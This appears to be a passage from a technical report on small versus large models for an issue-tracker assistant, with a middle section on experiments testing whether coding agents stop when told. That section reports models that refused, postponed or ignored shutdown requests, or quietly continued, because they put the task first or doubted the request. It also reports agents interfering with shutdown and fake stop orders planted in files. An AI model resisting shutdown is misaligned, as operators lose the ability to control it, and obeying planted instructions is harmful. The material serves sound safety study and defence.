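If the small model passes, the team can run it beside the old one on new reports. Only the old model's labels take effect, and maintainers review the reports that the two models label differently. The team pays for both models for a few weeks, but this can expose problems with kinds of reports missing from the old records, such as those about a feature released yesterday. Wang's model had not yet handled live work, so all its results come from replaying records.

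Shukla and colleagues recommend switching a small group of users to the new model first, with a rollback procedure ready. A feature flag can select the model for each report, so the team can return to the old model with one change. The team should test the rollback while it still has access to the old model, because the supplier may retire it.

The small model will need retraining when the product or the labels change. Corrections from users help, but somebody has to check them. At NVIDIA, a language model flagged 140 questions as sent to the wrong place, but only 32 of them had been. Each retrained model has to pass the same tests as the original.

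### What LoRA trains

Teams usually fine-tune a language model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. If W is a matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, and *x* is its input, the original model computes W*x*. With LoRA, it computes:

output = W*x* + (α ÷ *r*) × BA*x*

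B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is small, and α sets the strength of the addition. Training changes only A and B, which together contain *r* × (*d* + *k*) numbers.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At a rank of 32, LoRA trains 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144 numbers for that matrix, 1/64 as many. Kanatov and colleagues applied LoRA to seven matrices in each of the 32 layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which gave 83,886,080 trainable parameters, or 1.03% of the adapted model.

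This reduces what the team has to update and store, but it does not cut the computation for training by a factor of 64, because every example still has to pass through all the frozen weights. At 16 bits each, those 84 million numbers take up about 168 MB, compared with 16 GB for the full model. A team can therefore keep a separate addition for each task and restore an earlier version by loading one small file. Kanatov and colleagues also stored the frozen weights at four bits each during training, a combination called QLoRA, which lets a model of this size fit on a single graphics processor.

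### Sending only the hard cases to a large model

Even a well-trained small model will find some reports too difficult. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends using small models by default and large ones as a fallback for the most challenging cases. If the small model tries every request first, the expected cost of a request is:

cost of the small model + share escalated × cost of the large model

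Suppose a call to the small model costs 1 unit and a call to the large one costs 20. If the router escalates 20% of requests to the large model, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units, compared with 20 for using only the large model. The saving disappears if the router escalates 95% of requests, because the team then pays for both models nearly every time.

Quality, which the formula does not measure, depends on *which* requests the router escalates. Suppose 200 of 1,000 bug reports are hard to label. Both models label 95% of the easy reports correctly, but the small model labels only 50% of the hard ones correctly, compared with 90% for the large model.

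| Reports sent to the large model | Average cost | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 860 |
| 200 chosen at random | 5 | 876 |
| The 200 hard ones | 5 | 940 |
| All, without the small model | 20 | 940 |

A perfect router matches the large model's quality for a quarter of the price. A router that can't identify hard reports costs as much as the perfect one but gains only 16 correct labels, because most of the money goes on reports the small model would have labelled correctly, while most of the hard ones stay with the small model.

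Recognising hard reports is difficult because a model's stated confidence may not indicate whether its answer is right. In one of Gupta's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave every ticket a confidence of 100% and was right on 46% of them, so no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Logistic regression gave more useful probabilities. When Gupta sent every ticket below 60% to a person, the share of all tickets that went to the wrong place fell from 15.3% to 3.5%. By Gupta's cost figures, people then had to sort about 30% of the tickets.

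### A short list of possible answers

A classifier can return only its fixed labels, so it can't reveal a password or invent a command, even if it has learned its task badly.

When a model writes text, the surrounding program has to restrict the output to a list of permitted answers or reject anything else. One small Llama model in Gupta's study often began with a friendly introduction that used up its output limit, and the program could not read 15% of its answers. Radovič and colleagues let their program send a list of permitted choices with each question.

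A permitted answer can still be wrong. NVIDIA's assistant sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the part that handles public holidays instead of the part that handles company policies, where the answer was. Both were valid destinations. In Kanatov and colleagues' study, the fine-tuned Llama model identified only 36% of the critical bug reports. A team that used its labels to decide what to read first could read about a spelling mistake before a serious security hole. An attacker might also word a report to get a particular label from the classifier.

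A team that uses a small classifier still has to consider what each wrong label would cause. The damage is small if a label only changes the order of a list that people read to the end, but even a seven-label classifier can do a lot of harm if another program deletes everything labelled "spam".

### The issue-tracker assistant without the large model

The maintainers could use a classical classifier, trained on their old reports, to label new ones. It will be less accurate on some labels than others. In *Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification* (2025), a small baseline model did noticeably worse on questions than on feature requests. The assistant could leave these harder reports to a person whenever the classifier's probability is low.

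Gupta's cost rule gives a way to set the limit. If a correct automatic decision costs nothing, automation is worthwhile when:

chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake ≤ cost of asking a person

If a wrong label is five times as bad as asking a maintainer, the classifier should apply a label only when the estimated probability that it is correct is at least 80%. Wrongly closing a genuine report is much worse. If that is 50 times as bad as asking, the threshold for closing a report rises to 98%, and the assistant's probabilities would have to be accurate at that level, which is another reason to leave closing to a person.

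The assistant can still help find duplicates. Search can pick out the 20 most similar old reports, and a small model can reorder them for the maintainer. Hu and Ramachandran tried this arrangement on old conversations, and a four-billion-parameter model put slightly more of the relevant passages in the top five than search alone. An eight-billion-parameter model made the results worse, so maintainers should compare any such model with plain search before they keep it.

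Drafting replies is the only job here that clearly needs a model that generates text. The team could keep a hosted model for it and have a maintainer approve each reply, or stop offering automatic replies.

At 50 reports a day, saving money is a poor reason to replace the large model. It would cost about $18 a month at the prices assumed earlier, less than the value of one hour of a maintainer's time. Wang's agency software makes up to 1,000 decisions for a single shift, and there the small model would cost roughly a seventh as much per decision as the large one if its hardware stayed fully busy. For the issue tracker, better reasons are that the classifier can run on an ordinary computer, keeps the reports it labels in-house and can't do anything except choose a label. A classical classifier has all these advantages and would take perhaps a day to build. Fine-tuning a language model would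 take much longer, and the maintainers should probably try it only if the classifier's mistakes are wasting a significant amount of their time.

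## Experiments on whether agents stop when told

Unlike a classifier that returns one label, an agent that works through many steps has a long task to interrupt, and the easiest way to interrupt it is to send it a message. In a large 2026 test of this method, seven current models stopped in the great majority of cases, but every model failed at least occasionally, and some of the models that complied most often also stopped for fake requests.

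### The off-switch game

Theoretical work on off switches predates today's language models. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

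Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Switching itself off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for the human to decide, and the human never makes mistakes, the human allows the action if it is good and prevents it if it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the robot does best by leaving the switch alone.

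Real people press the wrong button sometimes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth:

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is 90% sure that its action is good, acting at once is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9 − 10*e*, so waiting is better only if the human is wrong less than 10% of the time. In this example, a robot that favours acting should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the human ever makes a mistake.

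A machine is sometimes right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. They also warn against making a machine as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the game to any pattern of robot beliefs and human mistakes, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) extended it to repeated decisions, in which an agent learns when to ask and when to act alone.

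Developers don't program issue-tracker assistants to make these calculations, and a language model may ignore a message for reasons unrelated to expected value. Still, the game suggests two reasons to look for in experiments when an agent doesn't stop. The agent may be sure that its work is worth finishing, or it may doubt that the message reflects what its operator wants.

### How often current models stop

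In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on software work. They took the recorded history of an agent's task, cut it off partway, inserted a stop request and observed what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check whether the request came from the operator.

The check relied on a digital signature. A controller, an ordinary program outside the agent's reach, signed each request with a secret key. The agent's instructions contained a short fingerprint that identified the operator's key. If the model asked for a check, the controller verified the signature and reported the result. The model could also stop without checking.

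The researchers used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified contains real GitHub issues for an agent to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 contains hard command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. The researchers used six kinds of stop request: a plain instruction to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, an urgent production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget. They sampled ten positions for each combination of history and request, and planned 63,000 tests in total.

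When told to stop, the models refused, postponed stopping or kept working in an average of 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The rates varied widely between models.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
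| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

These rates leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the work, such as empty or malformed ones. Such replies made up another 2.4% of the total on SWE-bench, 6.0% on Terminal-Bench and 1.9% on SWE-chat. Some may be harmless, but a program that waits for the agent to confirm a stop would not get that confirmation. If these replies count as failures, the models failed to stop in nearly 10% of the Terminal-Bench tests.

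Even a low rate matters to a team running many agents. If a fault starts 100 runs, and each has an independent 3.6% chance of ignoring a stop request, the chance that at least one carries on is about 97%. At GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of 0.3%, it is still about 26%.

A team that changes models also has to retest this behaviour. In a smaller test, Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models a plain instruction to stop during 50 SWE-bench tasks, which the models had no way to verify. Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, failed to stop in 78% of the tasks. The much more capable Sonnet 5 failed in 44%, and Qwen was the only model of its size that the researchers named, so the test doesn't show that small models are generally worse at stopping. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Pegatron ran on its own hardware, stopped every time.

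### Why some models carried on

The researchers used another model to classify the agents' reasons for not stopping. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (38.6% of cases). Most of these cases came from Qwen, which seldom used the available check before dismissing the request. On SWE-chat, the most common reason was that the task came first (25.8%). On SWE-bench, about half of the agents that carried on gave no reason, and another 14.4% said they had nearly finished.

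These stated reasons may not have caused the behaviour, but they fit both possibilities that the off-switch game suggests. Verifying the request removes only one of them. In one case, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. Of the SWE-chat replies counted as non-compliant, 60.8% came after the controller had confirmed the signature.

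Confusion over the commands may explain part of that figure. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat cases with a labelled reason, the agent agreed to stop but used the command for postponing. This happened most often after a plain instruction to stop, which Qwen failed to follow in 18.2% of its SWE-chat tests. An interface with a single "stop" command might have produced better results, but it would have hidden real attempts to delay.

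Wording also had a clear effect. On SWE-bench, models ignored the budget warning more often than any other request, although it explicitly told them to stop. Kimi apparently treated one such warning as a deadline, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". If the issue-tracker assistant reaches its spending cap, the program should block further calls rather than tell the assistant that its money is running out.

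The timing of the request had a less consistent effect. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of the history to 1.2% near the end, partly because more agents claimed to be nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% by the end. A team therefore can't assume that an agent is easiest to stop early.

An alert triggered by refusals would miss most of the failures on the two benchmarks. Only 17% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench used the commands for refusing or postponing. In most of the others, the agent issued its next command.

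### Verification and fake stop requests

Before adding signatures, the researchers ran a smaller version of the test in which the stop request was plain text that the agent couldn't verify. On Terminal-Bench, the published failure rates without and with verification were 47.5% and 11.7% for Qwen, 29.1% and 3.9% for Kimi, and 23.0% and 0% for Fable 5.

This comparison makes verification look somewhat better than it was, because empty and malformed replies count as failures only in the runs without it. The table below corrects for this by counting every reply other than a stop as a failure in both sets of runs. Its last column covers the opposite mistake, stopping when the agent should continue. The researchers planted unauthorised orders to halt, supposedly from a human overseer, in files and query results that the agent read during its task. Each model encountered 32 of these orders and should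 have kept working each time.

| Model | Did not stop, with verification | Did not stop, without verification | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
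| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Six of the seven models still did better with verification on this count, but DeepSeek did much worse. The signed version also named a trusted operator and included a line in every request saying that the operator had signed it. The improvement may come partly from these instructions rather than from the signature check.

Without verification, the models that obeyed more of the genuine stop requests mostly obeyed more of the planted ones too. Gemini stopped for nearly all genuine requests and for 26 of the 32 planted ones, whereas Qwen stopped for no planted requests but ignored almost half of the genuine ones. DeepSeek balanced the two errors best. Each model received only 32 planted requests, 20 of them in code files, so the exact order of the models is uncertain, but the gap between Gemini and Qwen is too large to be due to chance.

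A false stop order does little harm to the issue-tracker assistant. If somebody hid one in a bug report, new reports would wait until a maintainer noticed. A false order would be much worse for an agent that watches a network for intruders, because an intruder could turn the agent off by leaving a note in a file.

The experiment doesn't show that signatures solve this problem, because the researchers planted fake requests only in the runs without verification. Every signature check that the controller completed on the two benchmarks confirmed a genuine request. GPT-5.6-Sol completed a check in only 6.9% of the main Terminal-Bench tests, yet it stopped in 99.7% of them. A signature doesn't protect a model that stops without checking it, and an attacker could easily copy the line claiming that the operator had signed the request. I would therefore have the controller check every stop request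 before the model sees it, rather than let the model choose whether to check.

### How far the results carry over

The models in these tests were continuing recorded histories, and the researchers blocked any task commands the models issued. The results therefore show what a model proposed to do after a stop request, but not whether a live agent would have completed the action or whether an agent that agreed to stop would have stayed off after a restart.

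The agents were also doing ordinary software work when the request arrived, but operators often need to stop an agent that has already gone wrong. I expect those agents to stop less reliably, though this experiment can't show by how much.

It also does not test whether an agent would try to keep the operator from asking it to stop. In earlier experiments by other researchers, some models interfered with a shutdown so they could finish their task.

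Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. To estimate how recognisable these tests were, the researchers asked two other models to rate transcripts from 0 for real use to 1 for an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts averaged about 0.95 and 0.98. Adding the stop request made the SWE-chat transcripts look much more like a test, raising their score from 0.43 to 0.79. However, the same two models gave transcripts of real use an average of 0.81, so they tended to rate even real use as a test. Their ratings also don't measure what the tested models noticed. SWE-chat's realism is an advantage over the benchmarks, but the tested models may still have known they were being tested.

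### Stopping somebody else's agent

All these tests assume that the operator wants the agent to stop. A website owner may also want to stop a stranger's agent, for example one collecting personal data from the site. The website owner can't turn off the agent's flag or revoke its key, and may be able to influence it only through the text on the page.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* tests whether agents stop when told, using a benchmark called KillBench in which web agents carry out harmful tasks and encounter text meant to halt them. The most effective of four texts stopped the agents immediately in about 47% of the runs in which they read it. The results varied widely by model. Averaged over the four texts, the rate was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma 4. These figures are upper bounds on what a website could achieve, because the benchmark made sure that the agent received the text, whereas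 a real agent might never visit the page containing it or might drop that part of the page.

The texts also stopped legitimate agents. Without them, an agent based on GPT-5.2 completed 79% of a set of harmless tasks. It completed 22% with the text that worked best on average against harmful agents, and less than 2% with two of the others. With the fourth text it completed 48%, but that text hardly stopped harmful agents. A site that used one of the effective texts on every page would block many of its visitors' assistants along with the harmful agents.

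This approach offers little to the maintainers of an issue tracker. If a stranger's agent floods them with reports, they can suspend its account or limit how many reports each account may file, whatever model the agent uses.

### What to use a stop request for

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) directly compared requests to stop with enforcement, mostly on older models. Agents were checking the health of a server when a message told them to halt. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini obeyed none of the 40 requests and ran about 2.5 more commands on average. They never mentioned the request when it appeared in a command's output, and although they always mentioned it when it appeared in the conversation, they still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs of the same task, even though the request was in the command output.

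In a further test with six models, Munirathinam added an ordinary program that ended the agent's run as soon as it detected the halt message. The program stopped all 120 runs that contained the message, whereas the message alone stopped 28. The program stopped none of the 60 runs without a halt message. These results are not surprising, since the program doesn't rely on the model's decision, but they confirm that it worked with six real models.

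This program looks for a fixed marker in whatever the agent's tools return, so anyone who can put that marker in a file or web page can stop the agent. It would fail the planted-request test more reliably than Gemini did. Enforced stops therefore need authentication as much as requests to stop do, and the stop command should arrive through a separate channel that bug reports and other task data can't reach.

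*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes several ways to keep untrusted data from determining what an agent does. In one, the agent commits to a sequence of tool commands before it reads any outside data, so planted text can't add a command to the plan. The planted text can still affect the details of a planned command, such as what the agent writes in a comment.

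Signing stop commands helps if the team understands what a signature proves. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a study of robots, explains that a valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved a message and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the order is sensible. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) points out that a program that automatically signs everything it receives will also sign an attacker's text, which then looks authentic. The team should therefore use the key for stop commands for nothing else. Biyani and colleagues included the task's identifier and the time in each signed request, which makes it harder to reuse an old stop command against a new task.

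If the assistant hands work to other agents, the stop command has to reach them too. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes signing every prompt and linking it to the one it came from, so the receiving agent can trace an instruction back to its source. A signed stop command could be passed along the same chain, but cutting off each agent's access directly would be more reliable.

Sometimes the maintainers want to change the task rather than end it, such as by telling the assistant to stop closing reports but keep labelling them. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests a similar situation, in which users add to, revise or withdraw part of a request while an agent is working on a website. Such interruptions are still difficult for strong models, according to Munirathinam. The maintainers can avoid the problem by blocking only the command that closes reports.

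A stop request is still useful because the agent may hold the only record of what it was about to do. When a maintainer presses the switch, the program should immediately block all further changes to the tracker. In the few seconds before it cuts the agent's access, the program can also send a signed request for a list of unfinished work. The list might show, for example, that report 212 has a comment announcing a closure that never happened. If no list arrives, the maintainers have to find this out from the log.

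## Experiments comparing small and large models

A small model that can only return a label does less that a team might need to stop, but it is useless if too many of its labels are wrong. In experiments, small models trained for one task often match or beat large models given only written instructions, especially at sorting texts into categories. Most of that advantage comes from the training, since large models given the same training tend to do slightly better. Small models do much worse at long or open-ended work.

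### Labelling bug reports

In *Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification*, researchers had models label reports from five open-source projects as bugs, feature requests or questions, which is close to what the issue-tracker assistant does. They used 1,500 reports for training and another 1,500 for testing. Their main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of reports given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of reports deserving a label that get it):

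F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They averaged this over the labels, so that each label counts equally.

| Model | Training on the projects' reports | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None, only a prompt | 65.5% |
| Small baseline model | Yes | 82.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.7% |

With the same training, GPT-4o beats the small model by 3 points, or 45 of the 1,500 test reports. The small model leads by 17 points in the first two rows, but there the two models were not trained the same way. The 3-point figure may overstate GPT-4o's lead, because for each project the researchers kept whichever of two text-cleaning methods worked better, apparently judging by the test reports.

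The prompt was also weak, because it asked for one of three words without explaining what they meant. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (Gupta and Wright, 2026) tested six large models on 428 hand-labelled reports and found that better instructions can help. Rewording the prompt soon stopped helping, but splitting the decision into two questions, first whether the report describes a real bug and then where the bug comes from, improved the results of five of the six models. Most of the remaining errors came from the first question, which matters most for an issue tracker.

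A second test in *Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification* used 15,000 training reports and 15,000 test reports from a larger collection. GPT-4o scored 80.7% and cost just over $100 to train and test. GPT-4o-mini scored 80.4% for under $10, and an open-weight model with eight billion parameters scored 59.3% for under $1. The open-weight model had a different prompt and training method, so its poor result doesn't show that eight billion parameters are too few for the task.

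Some of the errors were probably in the test itself. One report whose title began with "Bug:" had the official label "question", so a model that called it a bug was marked wrong.

### Other classification tests

In 2023 and 2024, trained small models usually beat prompted large ones at classifying texts. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) cites two comparisons from 2024 in which the small models did better if they had enough labelled data. Later large models have narrowed the gap. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, large models given no training examples often matched or beat trained small ones at recognising sentiment, topic and genre.

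*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares three small models from the BERT family with prompted versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. BERT models assign labels to text but don't generate text. The table gives the best F1 score for each group and the range of costs across all the models.

| Task | Training examples | Trained small model | Prompted large model | Cost per million requests, small | Cost per million requests, large |
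|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 25,000 | 94.8% | 96.5% | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| Sentiment of short phrases | 47,144 | 94.4% | 94.4% | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| Topic of news articles | 120,000 | 94.6% | 91.4% | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| Type of encyclopedia entry | 560,000 | 99.4% | 98.8% | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

The costs for the small models are based on a server that is always busy, and they exclude the cost of labelling data. Labelling 25,000 film reviews at ten seconds each would take about 69 hours. Both large models now have stronger successors, so a prompted model might do better on the news articles today.

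The large models did best on the film reviews, which are the longest texts of the four. They may handle long texts better, but they may also have seen these reviews in training, since the reviews have been public for years. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) checked for this problem with tables by testing language models on 24 well-known datasets and on eight published after October 2024, too late for the models to have learned them. All the models scored lower on the new datasets, but a specialised table model given 16 labelled examples dropped by a similar amount, so the new datasets were probably harder. This suggests that earlier exposure didn't inflate the scores on tables much, but the result may not apply to film reviews.

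Two more studies help to separate the effect of training from that of size. Gondara, Sayle and colleagues (2025), in *Small or Large?*, classified healthcare texts. With prompts alone, the large model beat the small ones, but the small ones beat it after they were trained. The study did not train the large model. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) compared prompting and training on the same models and found that training added more than 30 points at every size. A team that sees a trained small model beat a prompted large one should therefore ask how the large one would perform with training. The team may still choose the small model, since it can be cheaper and easier to control.

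### What an average score hides

Kanatov and colleagues had eleven model configurations assign one of four severity levels to each of the same 2,000 bug reports from the Eclipse project. They used 16,000 other reports for training.

| Model | Average F1 | Critical reports found | Time per report on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four classical classifiers voting together | 47.9% | 51% | Under 0.001 seconds |
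| CodeBERT, trained, 125 million parameters | 51.8% | 47% | 0.05 seconds |
| Llama 3, trained, 8 billion parameters | 52.6% | 36% | 1.3 seconds |
| Qwen 2.5, trained, 7 billion parameters | 48.5% | 69% | 1.4 seconds |
| Llama 3, prompted only | 30.5% | 16% | 1.4 seconds |

Llama has the highest average but finds barely half as many critical reports as Qwen, whose average is lower because it recognises only 21% of minor reports. Qwen is therefore the better choice for a team that mainly wants to catch emergencies. Llama's lead over CodeBERT in average could be due to chance, although Llama has about 65 times as many parameters and takes 27 times as long.

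No model in the table is good enough to decide alone what maintainers read. Most missed critical reports were labeled only one level too low, so a maintainer could read everything that Llama labels major or critical. This would catch 95% of the critical reports in the test, but the maintainer would read 57% of all reports. With the mix of severities in the Eclipse archive, that share would rise to about 74%.

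A model can look reliable on a rare category because the test has too many examples of it. Only 6.6% of the archive's reports with a usable severity label are trivial, but the test contained roughly equal numbers of each severity. About half of the reports that Qwen called trivial in the test were trivial, and Kanatov and colleagues estimate that fewer than a quarter would be with the archive's mix.

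Copies of training reports in the test set also distorted the comparison. A random forest, one of the classical methods, labelled 86% of the copies correctly but only 46% of the other reports. The trained Llama model did only slightly better on the copies, labelling 56% of them correctly compared with 52% of the other reports. Leaving copies in the test set therefore favours some methods more than others.

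The scoring program can be wrong too. The study grew out of a master's thesis whose program added one invented correct answer for every four real answers. A model with a true accuracy of 53% would have scored about 62%. Kanatov and colleagues found the error, recomputed every figure and published the individual predictions, which is a good reason to trust the new numbers.

### Unfamiliar, long and changed inputs

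Training for one kind of task can make a small model worse at another. Iqbal and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-9B with Nimble-9B, the same model after extra training on 2,676 invented decisions. The extra training made the model's confidence more accurate when it sorted requests to a digital assistant, but its F1 score for recognising sentiment in financial news fell by 12 points.

Long reports cause a simpler problem. CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so it processed only the beginning of 13% of the Eclipse reports. If one of these reports ends with the crash log that explains it, the useful part is cut off. A team that notices the problem can move the log to the front or shorten it.

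Changes in how often each category occurs did less harm than one might expect. Iqbal and colleagues simulated 2,000 such changes and measured how well each model's confidence matched its accuracy. They compared DeBERTa, a trained classifier, with Jev, a hosted model that chooses between options the customer describes. The average effect on the two models differed by at most one percentage point on every dataset. However, the simulation kept the wording within each category the same, whereas after a major release the issue tracker would receive different bug reports as well as more of them.

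A team has to retrain a classifier to add a category, but can add one to a prompted model the same day by putting its label and a one-sentence explanation in the prompt.

### How many labelled examples a small model needs

Iqbal and colleagues trained DeBERTa on growing samples to find how many examples it needed to clearly beat Jev, which had no training examples. The number depended heavily on the task. On hate speech, 100 to 250 examples were enough, while sorting requests to a home assistant into 64 categories took 2,500 to 5,000 examples. With 150 categories of request, DeBERTa did not clearly win even with all 14,939 examples. A Qwen model with four billion parameters learned faster and overtook Jev with at most 2,500 examples on every task, though only marginally on the one with 150 categories.

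These figures understate the labelling work, because the researchers also used between 498 and 2,994 more labelled texts to choose the best version of each trained model, which a team with only 100 labels could not have done.

The differences between tasks probably depend on how well a label's name explains what the label means. A request to set an alarm is easy to recognise from the words "set an alarm". People disagree about where offensive speech becomes hateful, so a model needs examples to learn where the dataset's annotators drew the line. Issue tracker labels fall somewhere between these two cases. "Good first issue" in particular means whatever the maintainers think a newcomer can manage.

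Other studies suggest that a few hundred examples can be enough. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025), ten examples per category let a small model beat GPT-4 without task-specific training by more than 5% on two tasks, though they did not help with sentiment. In *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025), a model trained to identify customers' needs improved steadily from 75 to 600 examples and then stopped improving. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) proposes using a small labelled sample to predict how many examples are needed before anyone labels the rest. Maintainers who have old labelled reports can find the number directly by training on 100, 250, 500 and then 1,000 of them, stopping when the score levels off.

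### Tool calling

An agent has to choose the right tool and correctly fill in its inputs, such as the number of the report to label. *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (2025) tested this fairly by giving the same kind of training to models of three sizes from the same family.

| Parameters | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion | 50.0% | 78.8% |
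| 9 billion | 78.3% | 86.7% |
| 27 billion | 86.7% | 87.5% |

Each of the two smaller models did at least as well after training as the next larger one had before training. The largest gained almost nothing. A team that can train a nine-billion-parameter model would therefore lose less than a point by choosing it over the 27-billion one. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) similarly found that trained models with three billion parameters performed about as well as versions with seven billion. Training also improved results on tests from other sources, so the models had learned more than patterns specific to one dataset.

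In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with only 350 million parameters on 187,542 examples from a collection called ToolBench. It passed 77.6% of 1,100 ToolBench tasks, compared with 26.0% for ChatGPT and 2.7% for Claude.

This is weak evidence that the small model is better at using tools. It had been trained on ToolBench's own examples and answer format, while ChatGPT and Claude had only a prompt. Claude's score of 2.7% more likely reflects a problem with the format than an inability to choose tools. ChatGPT also graded the answers, and it judged the written steps without requiring any tool to run. The researchers, who work at Amazon's cloud business, acknowledge that the small model may not do as well outside ToolBench.

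*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* argues that a model's size matters less than strict formats and programs that check each call. The table above partly supports this, since training nearly closed the gap between the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters but did not close it for the smallest model.

### Code and open-ended reasoning

The evidence for small models is thinner here. *Using (Not-so) Large Language Models to Generate Simulation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o and two models with seven and eight billion parameters on translating descriptions of chemical reactions into a strict formal language. The prompts contained up to 70 worked examples, but none of the three models improved significantly after 20 to 30. If a small model still makes too many mistakes with that many examples, adding more is unlikely to help, and the team could try training it or use a larger model. These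 results may not apply to ordinary program code, which is far more complex than a language for chemical reactions.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected the results of 33 models on 21 datasets covering mathematics, code, logic and knowledge, among other subjects. Twenty of the models had about seven billion parameters. Different small models led in different subjects, so the overall average is a poor guide for a team that needs a model only for code. However, the researchers left out datasets on which all the small models did badly, and they tested large models on a partly different set of harder tasks, where GPT-5 had the best average. The benchmark therefore can't show exactly how far small models trail large ones, but the need for separate sets suggests that the gap is considerable.

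Long tasks are even harder, because one early mistake can ruin every later step. The smallest models that Radovič and colleagues tested rarely finished a long task. If the issue-tracker assistant had to search the code and propose a fix, the maintainers would have good reason to keep a large model for that part.

### Trials of routing

Routing can greatly reduce the cost of a narrow task. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) tested it on written survey answers. A small trained model labelled every answer and passed those with a confidence below 50% to GPT-3.5. The combination reached an F1 score of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 alone. If every call to GPT-3.5 cost about the same, at most 4.4% of the answers went to GPT-3.5.

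Routing did less well on the mixed questions in Li and colleagues' benchmark. The best method matched GPT-5's accuracy and cut the cost by up to 31.7%. Several others scored below GPT-5 at any cost. OpenRouter, a commercial service, scored 24.7% lower, although it chose from its own list of models. Methods that choose between just two models, usually a small and a large one, had particular trouble saving money without losing accuracy.

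The routers mostly failed on hard questions. On the 410 questions that at most three of the 20 small models could answer, two leading routers picked a model that answered correctly only 23% and 25% of the time. Choosing a model at random would have succeeded at most 15% of the time, so the routers had learned only a little about which model to pick.

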